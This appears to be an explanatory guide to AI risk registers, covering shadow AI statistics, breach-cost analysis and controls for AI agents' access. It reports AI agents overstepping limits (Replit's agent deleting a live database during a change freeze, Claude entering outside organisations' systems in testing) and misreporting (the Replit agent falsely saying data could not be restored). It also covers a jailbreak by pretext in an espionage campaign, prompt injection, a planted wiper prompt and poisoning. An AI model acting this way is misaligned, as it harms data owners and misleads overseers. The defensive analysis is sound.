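| When the employee leaves | The chats leave too | The employer can close the account |

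Providers change their terms, so the register should record when somebody last read them. A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats, including deleted ones. The order applied for several months and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

An AI account registered with a company email address can still be a personal subscription. In Akamai's data, 14.4% of conversations under corporate identities ran on such subscriptions. Akamai concludes that the providers used this data for training. That is too strong if some users had opted out, but the employer had no control over the opt-out setting.

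The broker may also have broken the law or a contract, even if the provider keeps the letter safe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a contract with any firm that processes personal data on its behalf, and an employee's private account doesn't provide one. If the disclosure counts as a personal data breach, the broker normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless harm to the customer is unlikely. A confidentiality agreement with a large client may also forbid sharing documents with any third party.

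The summary can also be wrong. If the claims handler copies it into the customer's file, colleagues will not know that a model wrote it, so they will have no reason to check it.

An unapproved agent may also hold passwords or access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password. The broker can't withdraw a token it doesn't know about, so the agent may still have access after its owner has changed jobs. The employee may not have chosen the agent at all, as when an unauthorised Cline release installed OpenClaw on developers' computers. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), only 46% of the organisations in IBM's study secured the accounts and keys that programs use in AI workflows.

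### Samsung in 2023, a US security agency in 2026

The best-known leak happened at Samsung, after its semiconductor division allowed employees to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about three weeks, one engineer pasted in faulty source code to get it corrected, another pasted in code for finding defective equipment, and a third employee entered a meeting transcript to have minutes written. Samsung first limited prompt length. In May it banned generative AI tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on other companies' servers. Later that year it presented its own model, Gauss, for internal use.

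In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but for official use only. According to Politico, CISA's parent department had blocked ChatGPT for most staff, but the acting head had obtained an exception. The uploads triggered automatic security alerts. Akamai describes the case as a mistake by a highly trained user doing routine work.

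Strictly speaking, neither case began as shadow AI, because the users had permission to use the tool, though not to put those particular data into it. An organisation that only keeps a list of approved tools would have missed both leaks.

### How common is it?

The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees at UK and US organisations with more than 500 people. The results, published in January 2026, showed that 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) adds that 86% used AI for work at least weekly.

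Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in December 2025 and January 2026. They came from 12 countries and worked at organisations with at least 1,000 people, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI outside the IT department's control.

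Technical measurements don't depend on people's memory. Netskope, a network security company, published results in January 2026 that came from millions of users between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026). Akamai used data from LayerX, a browser security company that it had bought. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes figures for company devices from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

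| Source | Method | What it counted | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | Survey | Employees who use unsanctioned AI tools | 49% | Protection against data theft |
| Lenovo | Survey | Employees who use AI outside IT's control | 20% to 33% | Computers and IT services |
| Netskope | Network data | AI users with personal accounts | 47%, down from 78% a year earlier | Monitoring and blocking |
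| Akamai | Browser data | AI conversations under personal identities | 47% | Browser security |
| Verizon | Data from company devices | AI users with non-corporate accounts | 67% | Security services |

One of the 47% figures is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations, so the match is a coincidence. About 55% of the conversations in Akamai's data took place outside a business licence if we include personal subscriptions under company email addresses (47.1% + 14.4% of 52.9%).

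Verizon's figure, which is much higher than Lenovo's, is a share of AI users rather than of all employees. Verizon counted 45% of employees as regular AI users. If 67% of those used non-corporate accounts, they were about 30% of all employees, which is within Lenovo's range.

The gap between Akamai's data, in which nearly 20% of employees used AI weekly, and BlackFog's 86% is harder to explain. Keen users may have been more likely to answer BlackFog's survey, while the browser tool behind Akamai's data misses what people do in other programs or on their own phones. The wording of the question also affects the result. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI at work at some time, but only 51% did so every week. Microsoft sells an approved alternative, so it too benefits from a high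 figure.

These differences hardly matter for a risk register. Even if only 20% of employees use unapproved AI, and each decides independently, a firm of 20 people has a 99% chance of having at least one such user (1 − 0.8²⁰).

### IBM's breach costs

IBM's yearly study is the usual source for the cost of shadow AI. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (IBM, 2025) asked 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI. One in five said they had, and another 11% were unsure. The next edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

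| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow AI incident reported | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

The average cost of breaches involving shadow AI rose by $760,000, but the average for all breaches rose by $550,000, so most of the increase was not specific to shadow AI. If the averages are simple means and 43% is a share of the organisations, those without a shadow AI incident paid an estimated $4.69 million in 2026, about $700,000 less than those with one. The same calculation for 2025 gives a gap of about $240,000.

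The better-known figure of $670,000 comes from a different comparison in the 2025 edition. Breaches cost organisations with a high level of shadow AI an average of $4.74 million, compared with $4.07 million for those with little or none. IBM calls the difference an "added breach cost for shadow AI", which implies that shadow AI caused it, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

An invented example shows how the same gap could arise without any such effect. Suppose there are 100 companies with complicated computer systems and 100 with simple ones. A breach costs $5 million at the first kind and $4 million at the second, whatever AI the staff use. Shadow AI is common at 80 of the complicated companies, where staff have more reason to look for shortcuts, and at 20 of the simple ones. The companies with a lot of shadow AI pay $4.8 million per breach on average (80 × $5 million + 20 × $4 million,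 divided by 100), and the others pay $4.2 million. The gap is $600,000, but removing every unapproved chatbot would not lower the cost of any breach.

IBM's data make this a realistic concern. Organisations with highly complex security systems paid $740,000 more per breach than those with simpler ones, and organisations badly short of security staff paid $1.57 million more. Both conditions could plausibly occur alongside shadow AI, and IBM examined each of its 30 cost factors in isolation, so its analysis cannot separate their effects. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a company that spends more on investigating a breach is more likely to discover unapproved tools.

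*Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) more carefully describes the 2026 figure as an association. To show a causal effect, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar companies, or follow companies that introduced approved tools at different times.

Two other features of IBM's study make its figures a poor basis for a register entry. The study includes only organisations that had a breach, so the 43% is not the chance that shadow AI will cause one. The 2025 edition also left out very small and very large breaches. Its cases involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so they were far larger than an incident involving a single pasted letter.

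### Score the data, not the habit

"Shadow AI exists" is a bad entry for a risk register. Its likelihood is 5 on the five-step scale in almost any company, but its impact can range from nothing for a pasted public press release to an expensive loss for a pasted customer list. "Customer records pasted into a personal account" is a better entry because it describes an event whose loss somebody can estimate.

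The insurance broker has 60 employees. With invented figures, its register could look like this:

| Event | Times a year | Average loss | Yearly loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's letter pasted into a personal account | 200 | €50 | €10,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| A file with 800 customer records uploaded to a personal account | 0.25 | €150,000 | €37,500 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A large client's confidential contract pasted into a personal account | 0.1 | €300,000 | €30,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

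The first loss is small because most pasted letters have no consequences and a few lead to a complaint. As a rough check on the second loss, IBM's 2025 figure of $166 per customer record in shadow AI incidents would give about $133,000 for 800 records, although the breaches IBM studied were larger.

If the broker had written only "shadow AI exists", an assessor thinking of the letters would have scored it 5 × 1 = 5. An assessor thinking of the customer file would have combined the frequency of the letters with the loss from the file and scored it 5 × 3 = 15. That score would rank above all three real risks, even though no single risk has both that frequency and that loss.

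The broker should get the frequencies from its own staff. It could use an anonymous survey to ask what they entered into AI tools last week, and promise not to punish anyone. Netskope's average of 223 policy violations a month per organisation can't replace that survey, because it counts only violations that software detected, and half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection rules for AI tools. Netskope's breakdown does suggest where to look, since 42% of the violations involved source code, 32% regulated data such as health or financial records, and 16% intellectual property such as contracts.

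### Bans or approved alternatives?

The argument for a ban is that a provider cannot leak data it never received. Netskope reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications, and considers blocking very effective. The number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number in use at an average organisation rose only from 6 to 8. In the 1% of organisations with the most applications, where controls were looser, the number in use rose from 47 to 89.

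This is decent evidence that blocking limits the variety of tools. It doesn't show that blocking reduces how much confidential data leaves the company, because one permitted chatbot can receive as much as ten. Most of the new applications would probably have attracted few users anyway. In Akamai's data, applications outside the ten most popular each reached fewer than 5% of employees on average, though there were many of them. Netskope, which sells blocking products, also cannot detect when an employee photographs the screen with a private phone.

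Supporters of approved alternatives argue that employees with work to finish will get around a ban. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company offered no approved option. This figure reflects opinions rather than behaviour after a ban. NCSC-IE similarly suggests that shadow AI exposure grows where only some staff have access to an approved tool, but its small survey did not measure this.

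Netskope's data are more informative. The share of AI users with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, while the share with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, as we would expect if approved accounts replace personal ones. However, the number of AI users at an average organisation tripled over the same period, so the number with personal accounts still rose. An organisation that had 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would now have 300, 141 of them with personal accounts.

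Buying an official tool doesn't end private use either. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. Fewer than 10% of companies had no such personal use, so at least three quarters of those with a subscription must have had it. In Netskope's data, 9% of AI users switched between personal and company accounts, which Netskope takes as a sign that the company version lacks features or convenience.

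None of these studies both followed the same employees before and after a ban and included their private phones, so the claim that bans merely lead employees to hide their AI use is plausible but unproven. I wouldn't expect it to hold equally for every tool. An employee who wants help with a letter can easily ask a chatbot on a private phone, but an agent needs access to the company mailbox to use it, and the company can refuse that access. A ban should therefore be easier to enforce for agents and browser extensions than for chatbots.

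A complete ban can still be right for a defence supplier that bans phones from the office. The insurance broker should block agents, extensions and providers it has no reason to trust, and offer an approved chatbot for other uses.

### Controls in order of cost

The costs below are invented, like the broker's losses, and each control has a different weakness.

| Control | Yearly cost for 60 employees | Main weakness |
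|---|---|---|
| One-page usage rule | €1,000 | Depends on employees remembering it |
| Approved tool on business terms, with single sign-on and a search for other tools | €18,000 for licences, €5,000 for the rest | Private phones remain invisible |
| DLP software | €15,000 | Misses reworded text and raises false alarms |
| Blocking all AI | €28,800 in lost working time | Employees may switch to private devices |

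The usage rule should specify which data employees may enter, since a list of tools goes out of date. For example, employees may put public text into any tool, customer records only into the approved one, and passwords into none. Organisations often lack even a basic rule like this. Alston & Bird (2026) report that 68% of the breached organisations in IBM's latest study had no policies to oversee AI use or manage shadow AI.

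The approved tool costs €25 per employee a month. The tool and the rule together cost €19,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if they prevent about a quarter of the €77,500 in expected losses. The tool probably saves working time as well, so the reduction in losses doesn't have to cover the whole cost.

Single sign-on lets employees open the approved tool with their normal company login, and lets the broker close all access when somebody leaves. To find other tools, the broker can check web traffic, expense claims, browser extensions and the AI settings of software it already owns. In IBM's 2025 study, only about 13% of organisations had an AI policy and regularly checked for unapproved AI (34% of the 37% with a policy).

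The case for DLP software is less clear. If the rule and the approved tool prevent 60% of the losses, uploads of the customer file would still account for €15,000 a year. Even if the software stopped every such upload, it would save no more of that money than it costs. The broker could instead let only two employees export customer records in bulk, which costs almost nothing.

The last row is based on the assumption that each employee would lose one hour of work a month under a complete ban, at €40 an hour. Blocking only agents is much cheaper. The broker can stop employees from installing unapproved programs, and an administrator can list the outside applications that have access to company mailboxes and revoke any token that nobody can explain.

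## How can an AI agent's access be misused, and how much access should it have?

Even if an organisation blocks unapproved agents, approved ones can do harm through the access it deliberately gave them. The loss depends on what an agent can do before anyone notices and how much of it can be reversed. The organisation should therefore decide how much loss it could bear, limit what the agent can do accordingly, and enforce those limits in ordinary software, not in the agent's instructions.

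### Four cases to keep apart

- An outsider steers the organisation's agent, for example through hidden text in an email or a tampered software update.
- An insider uses the agent to reach something they may not open themselves. A trainee at the housing association asks the assistant for a colleague's salary, and the assistant's account can read every personnel file.
- The agent errs within its permissions. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that deletes active files while looking for "old" ones.
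- Attackers bring their own agents. The victim may not use any AI at all.

A control for one case may do nothing for another. If the association keeps strangers' text away from the assistant, the trainee can still ask it about salaries. That request fails if the software checks the trainee's own rights first. The assistant can still delete the wrong files, so the association also needs a backup.

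An agent can also exceed its permissions when no attacker is involved. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports that the model entered the systems of three outside organisations on three occasions. A company whose agent did this could face legal claims from third parties as well as damage to its own data. A test environment therefore needs a network boundary that the agent cannot cross.

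### Are attackers' agents a new threat?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used the programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the attackers bypassed the model's safeguards by posing as a security company running defensive tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions.

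A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude invented some results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it found. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations, but it gave no figure for their losses.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents came in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages.

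Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary, adds that Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic closed the access the same day.

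Neither case requires a new entry in the risk register. The agents looked for weak points, got in and collected data, all of which an existing entry for intrusion covers. A separate entry for "attack by AI agents" would count the theft of the same customer file twice.

The existing lines need new figures. If only human work limits the number of attacks, a group that does just 10% to 20% of the work itself could run five to ten times as many. If the success rate stays the same, a company that expected one intrusion in 20 years (0.05 a year) would then expect at least 0.25 a year, and the likelihood of an intrusion would rise from 2 to 3 on the five-step scale. For phishing, the success rate may rise too, because an agent can research each employee and write a personal email. These are upper estimates, since attackers also need targets worth robbing, and defenders can use agents to find weaknesses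 first.

For attacks by AI agents, a note beside phishing and intrusion in the catalogue is enough. The best argument for a separate entry is speed, since a company that reads its security alerts the next morning may be too late if agents need less than 12 hours to find a way in. Cathedral's figure doesn't show how long human testers would have needed, however. A faster attack is also still an intrusion, so the company can raise the impact rating on the existing entry and shorten its response time.

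### Why a valid login proves so little

An organisation's own agent resembles two older threats, the malicious employee and the compromised service account. A service account is a login for a program, such as the one that makes nightly backups.

| | Malicious employee | Compromised service account | Misused agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legitimate | Legitimate account in the wrong hands | Legitimate |
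| Speed | A person's | A machine's | A machine's |
| Normal behaviour | Varied, but colleagues know the job | Narrow, so deviations stand out | Different for every request |
| Fear of consequences | Usually some | Depends on the attacker | None |

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that access rules for people rest on assumptions that fail for agents. Most employees act in good faith, audits and punishment deter many of the others, and nobody can open 10,000 files in an hour. Companies therefore often give employees much broader access than they need. The same access is more dangerous when given to an agent, which works much faster than a person and isn't deterred by the threat of being fired.

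A login identifies the account but not the reason for its request. If the log shows that the agent opened the file of the tenant in flat 12, a clerk may have asked for it, a stranger's email may have contained a hidden instruction to open it, or the agent may have confused two flats. The log entry would be the same in each case, so an investigator also needs the original request and the text the agent had read before opening the file.

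None of the incidents reported here involves an insider who exploited an agent, but an employer can deal with such a case privately.

### Three kinds of excess

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. An assistant that summarises an employee's incoming email can have all three:

- Its functionality is excessive if the email tool it uses can also send messages. The fix is a tool that can only read.
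- Its permissions are excessive if its login allows sending or deleting, whatever the tool offers. The fix is a login restricted to reading.
- Its autonomy is excessive if it sends drafts without asking. The fix is that the employee presses "send".

Limits on an agent's functions and limits on its permissions can fail separately, so one can still work when the other doesn't. If a developer removes a tool's "send" button but overlooks another function that can send, a login without permission to send still blocks the message. OWASP therefore wants the connected system, rather than the model, to decide whether an action is allowed.

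Giving an agent more autonomy can make a security flaw more serious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw, found by the company Manifold Security, that let other browser extensions trigger the agent Claude for Chrome to read a user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw "high", but "critical" for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent then reads the data silently.

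OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The risk names below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the examples are invented.

| | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a supplier's email makes an agent forward contracts |
| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent that should free disk space deletes the backups |
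| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | A trainee reads personnel files through an agent's broader account |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent installs a tampered update |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | An agent opens a spreadsheet and runs a program hidden in it |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | A customer's invented discount enters the agent's memory and affects later orders |
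| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | A payment agent obeys a forged message from the "purchasing agent" |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One agent misreads the stock as zero, a second orders 10,000 lamps and a third pays |
| 9 | Human–agent trust exploitation | A manager approves a wrong payment because the agent's summary sounds confident |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent that should reduce open complaints closes them unanswered |

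*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a good reminder of what can go wrong, but its categories overlap. It lists the tampered Amazon Q extension under tool misuse, although this was just as much a supply-chain attack. It also cites the Replit database deletion as an example of a rogue agent. That label suggests a problem with the agent's character, but Replit's main remedy was to separate two databases.

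### Replit and Amazon Q, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. While the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. A freeze on all changes was supposed to be in force. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said the data could not be restored. LatestLY quotes his later post that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work".

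The lasting loss was therefore mostly time and trust. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of test and live databases, a better restore function and a mode in which the agent can only plan. If the databases had been separated earlier, the same faulty command would have damaged only test data. The freeze was apparently only an instruction, which the agent could ignore.

The agent also produced the explanation that it had "panicked". The same process had just produced a false statement about recovery, so this explanation is poor evidence of the cause. An investigator should rely on the database's log, and anyone who needs the data back should try the restore function before believing that it won't work.

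Amazon Q is a programming assistant whose source code is partly public. An outsider submitted a change on 13 July 2025 and then planted a prompt meant to make the assistant wipe data. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the prompt went out with the official release on 17 July. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that total includes all earlier versions, so it is not the number of people at risk.

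AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the cause as an access token with too many rights in the software's build system. The planted code reached customers, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and withdrew the release. It acknowledged the problem on 23 July, six days after the release, and published a clean version the next day, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*.

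Amazon found no damage to customers, but only the attacker's mistake, or perhaps restraint, prevented it. TechRepublic reports that the prompt was supposedly meant as a warning about weak security. An assessor should score such an event by what the assistant could have deleted in six days rather than by the actual loss, which was zero.

### What determines the loss

In a hypothetical online lamp shop, one AI agent can only look up orders and answer questions about deliveries. A second can also issue refunds. The shop normally grants 300 refunds a day, averaging €50 each.

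| | Read-only agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of its credentials | Order records | Order records and the payment system |
| Reversibility | Nobody can make a disclosed address secret again | The shop can cancel a refund until the money leaves |
| Spending | Only the cost of running it | Up to €10,000 an hour in this example |
| Connected systems | One | Three, including the accounts |
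| Likely way to notice | A customer complains | An alert, or the next check of the accounts |

Suppose the refund agent misreads a new returns policy at 6 p.m. on a Friday and starts issuing 200 unjustified refunds an hour, at a cost of €10,000 an hour. If nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the shop loses €620,000, which is impact 3 on the five-step scale. If an alert brings someone in after half an hour, the loss is €5,000 and the impact is 1, so the time to notice matters more here than anything about the model.

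Damage is harder to contain when an agent is connected to more systems. An agent connected to three systems can carry data or a false entry from any of them to either of the others, so there are six routes (3 × 2). With ten systems, there are 90 (10 × 9).

Syed and colleagues base their risk tiers mainly on reversibility. They put healthcare, infrastructure and legal systems in the critical tier because harm there can be irreversible, and financial account management one tier lower because they consider harm there significant but recoverable. The shop should instead rate each action separately, because sorting by industry is too coarse. A hospital agent that suggests meeting times can do little lasting harm, while a payment to a criminal's account may never be recovered.

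Read-only access isn't always safer. If the first agent can search the records of all 50,000 customers, one successful attack could expose every address, which might cost far more than a few hours of wrong refunds. The shop can prevent this by having the order database release only the logged-in customer's records, so that the agent can't disclose anyone else's order, whatever text it has read.

### Controls and what they cost in usefulness

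An agent should have its own account. If it works under an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted, and the shop cannot lock out the agent without locking out the employee. But a separate account with broad rights creates the opening that the trainee used. OWASP therefore recommends carrying out each action with the rights of the person who requested it, so the agent may do only what both its own account and the employee's allow. This takes some administrative work, and employees will sometimes have to ask a colleague for a file that an agent with broader rights could have fetched.

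Least privilege means giving the agent only the access that its task needs, which is difficult to know in advance. Du and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, which narrows the list of tools before the agent starts. On DTap, a set of test tasks from 14 fields, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 11.2%, but the agent's success rate on tasks with no attack also fell, from 80.7% to 29.0%. Least privilege reduces performance much less for an agent with one fixed job, because the shop can work out once which tools a refund requires.

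Access also tends to grow after the first review. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record of each agent's tools, data, credentials, approval rules, logs and emergency stop, so that software can flag any change before an update goes live. The paper also gives each agent a risk score. Seven of the 13 open-source agents it examined combined high autonomy with powerful tools, yet only one scored "High" overall and none scored "Critical". The record is more useful than the score, and a spreadsheet is enough to keep one for a single agent.

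To limit the total damage, the shop needs a daily cap as well as a cap per refund, because 1,000 refunds of €49 would all pass a €50 limit. With a daily cap of €20,000, the faulty weekend costs at most €80,000, since it touches four calendar days. That lowers the impact from 3 to 2. The daily cap creates more work for staff in January, when customers return their Christmas presents. If returns double to 600 a day, staff have to handle the 200 that exceed the cap, which takes ten hours a day at three minutes each. The shop can raise the cap for that month, but someone has to remember to lower it afterwards.

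It can also pay refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and never more than the purchase price. An attacker then gains little from steering the agent. The only drawback is that staff have to deal with customers whose cards have expired.

Staging an action means preparing it without completing it. If the shop holds every refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel any that look wrong. But if a fault starts on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, 38 hours of refunds (€380,000 without a cap) will already have been paid. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault. Three days would be enough in this case, but customers would wait three days longer for their money. For deletions, the equivalent is a recycle bin that the agent cannot empty, which requires only storage space.

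Requiring a person's approval is the most obvious control, but it is easy to overuse. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue as a weakness, because people who see a constant stream of harmless requests stop reading them. In an invented example, three of the shop's 300 daily refunds are wrong, one of €400 and two of €30.

| | Approve all refunds | Approve refunds over €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 300 | 30 |
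| Time at one minute each | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 30% | 90% |
| Average loss prevented a day | €138 | €360 |

The shorter list takes a tenth of the time to review and prevents more loss, because the reviewer still reads it. The result depends on the assumed catch rates, which the shop can check by adding a few false requests, as the insurance broker can test its reviewers with false answers.

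Someone also has to decide correctly which actions need no approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that some commands for searching and displaying files could run without human confirmation, which became a risk when a file contained malicious instructions. The approver should see the amount, recipient and order recorded by the shop's own software, because the agent's summary may repeat an error in its request.

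OWASP notes that logs and rate limits do not prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage. Logging takes little away from an agent's usefulness, though the log may contain personal data and so need protection. The agent must not be able to change the log. An alert on the hourly total of refunds would have caught the Friday fault within an hour, if somebody was on call to receive it.

A stop procedure specifies who may switch off the agent, how, and what happens to unfinished work. Someone has to disable the agent's account, withdraw its access tokens and cancel any waiting refunds, because telling it to stop is not enough, as Lemkin's freeze showed. At €10,000 an hour, a stop that takes ten minutes costs about €1,700, while one that has to wait for an absent administrator could cost many times that. The shop should practise the procedure once or twice a year, with staff handling refunds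 by hand in the meantime, because they may otherwise have forgotten how when an incident happens.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A small company may want a simple test of whether an agent needs supervision at all. Meta proposed one in October 2025, building on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
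- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, through human approval or some other reliable check. Willison's version concerns data theft, while Meta's third property also includes changes such as a deletion or a payment.

The shop's refund agent has all three properties, because it reads customers' messages, has access to the payment system and sends money. The shop could have a person approve its refunds. It could also remove the untrustworthy input by letting customers choose the order and the reason from a menu, so that the agent never sees free text. A menu would work for a broken lamp but not for a complicated complaint, which would go to staff.

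The rule is easy to remember and to check, but it addresses only prompt injection. Replit's agent took its instructions from its own user. It had only two of the three properties, access to important data and the ability to change them, so the rule would have allowed it to work unsupervised. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive permissions. The rule also doesn't stop the trainee, whose request comes from inside the organisation. A company that has applied the rule still needs caps and backups.

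### Limits on a whole task

Most access rules check one action at a time. Du and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University, argue that this misses harm that builds up. An agent may have permission to restart a service, for example, but if it restarts the service again and again, nobody can use it. Their system, RATION, keeps a running count for each task:

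1. Before the task starts, a language model extracts the limits contained in the user's request, such as "send only to this address", "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails".
2. It assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. From past runs, RATION knows which tools such tasks use, and how many tool calls, changes and tokens they normally need.
3. Ordinary software checks each tool request. It blocks any that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the list.
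4. If the agent is doing more than 95% of similar past runs did, the software holds the request and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half.

The researchers tested RATION on four sets of tasks with indirect prompt injection. "Ordinary tasks" are those without an attack.

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
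|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

RATION reduces an agent's usefulness far less than Tool Filter does, but about one in six attacks on DTap still succeeded. In the telecommunications part of DTap, attacks that adapt to the defence raised the success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly by exploiting the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trusted. After the researchers added a step that restores the original descriptions, the adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

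The simplest parts of RATION accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. In the same telecommunications tasks, limiting single actions based on the user's request cut the success rate of attacks from 42.3% to 17.2%. Adding limits on totals brought the rate to 14.7%, and adding the list of usual tools brought it to 6.4%. Thresholds from past runs did not lower it further in these tasks, though they cut it from 5.9% to 1.4% on AgentDyn. An organisation can therefore get much of the benefit from fixed limits on recipients, amounts and tools, without building RATION.

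The approach may also help with errors. In one test without an attacker, a requested web page was missing, and undefended agents reacted unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for instance by trying addresses nobody had asked for. Agents with RATION never reacted unsafely. The percentages in this test are all multiples of one twelfth, so it may have had only 12 runs. If so, the true failure rate with RATION could still be as high as about 22%.

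A company with agents from several suppliers may have to set up such limits separately in each product. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is intended to avoid this. It defines points at which other software can inspect or stop an agent's next step, and a common way to write rules for different products. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation. The standard could make limits less work to maintain, but only in products whose makers adopt it, and each company still has to choose the limits.

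RATION's own counts would not be enough for the lamp shop. A wrong refund of €5,000 is a single tool call, just like one of €5, so it would hardly register as unusual activity. The thresholds also rise after each warning, so one that starts at ten changes goes up to 15 after the first and 22 after the second. Du and colleagues suggest that users add measures for their own field, which for the shop means euros refunded per day. The daily limit should be set in the payment system, where neither the agent nor a customer's message can raise it.

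## What does a finished register look like, and which controls come first?

A finished register has one row for each loss event, with figures before and after controls and a named person responsible for it. In the invented example below, two limits on what an AI agent can pay out and send come first, because they reduce expected loss more per euro than a filter designed to recognise attacks.

The example is a travel-booking firm with 400 employees. Its support agent reads customers' emails, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Employees use chatbots, some through private accounts. The firm also fine-tunes a model on hotel reviews scraped from public websites and uses it to write the hotel descriptions on its own site. The firm's figures are illustrative, so another company can reuse the method but would need its own numbers.

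### One sentence per threat

Each sentence gives the source of the threat, its route, the asset and the loss.

- Prompt injection: a fraudster hides instructions in an email, an agent with access to refunds and bookings follows them, and the firm loses €800,000 in refunds and €200,000 through leaked passport data.
- Hallucination: the support agent invents a visa rule in a reply, a customer relies on the firm's advice and misses a flight, and the firm pays €1,500 in compensation.
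- Training data poisoning: a hotel owner posts fake reviews on a site that the firm scrapes, the fine-tuned model describes a half-built resort as finished, and the firm spends €200,000 on rehousing guests and retraining the model.
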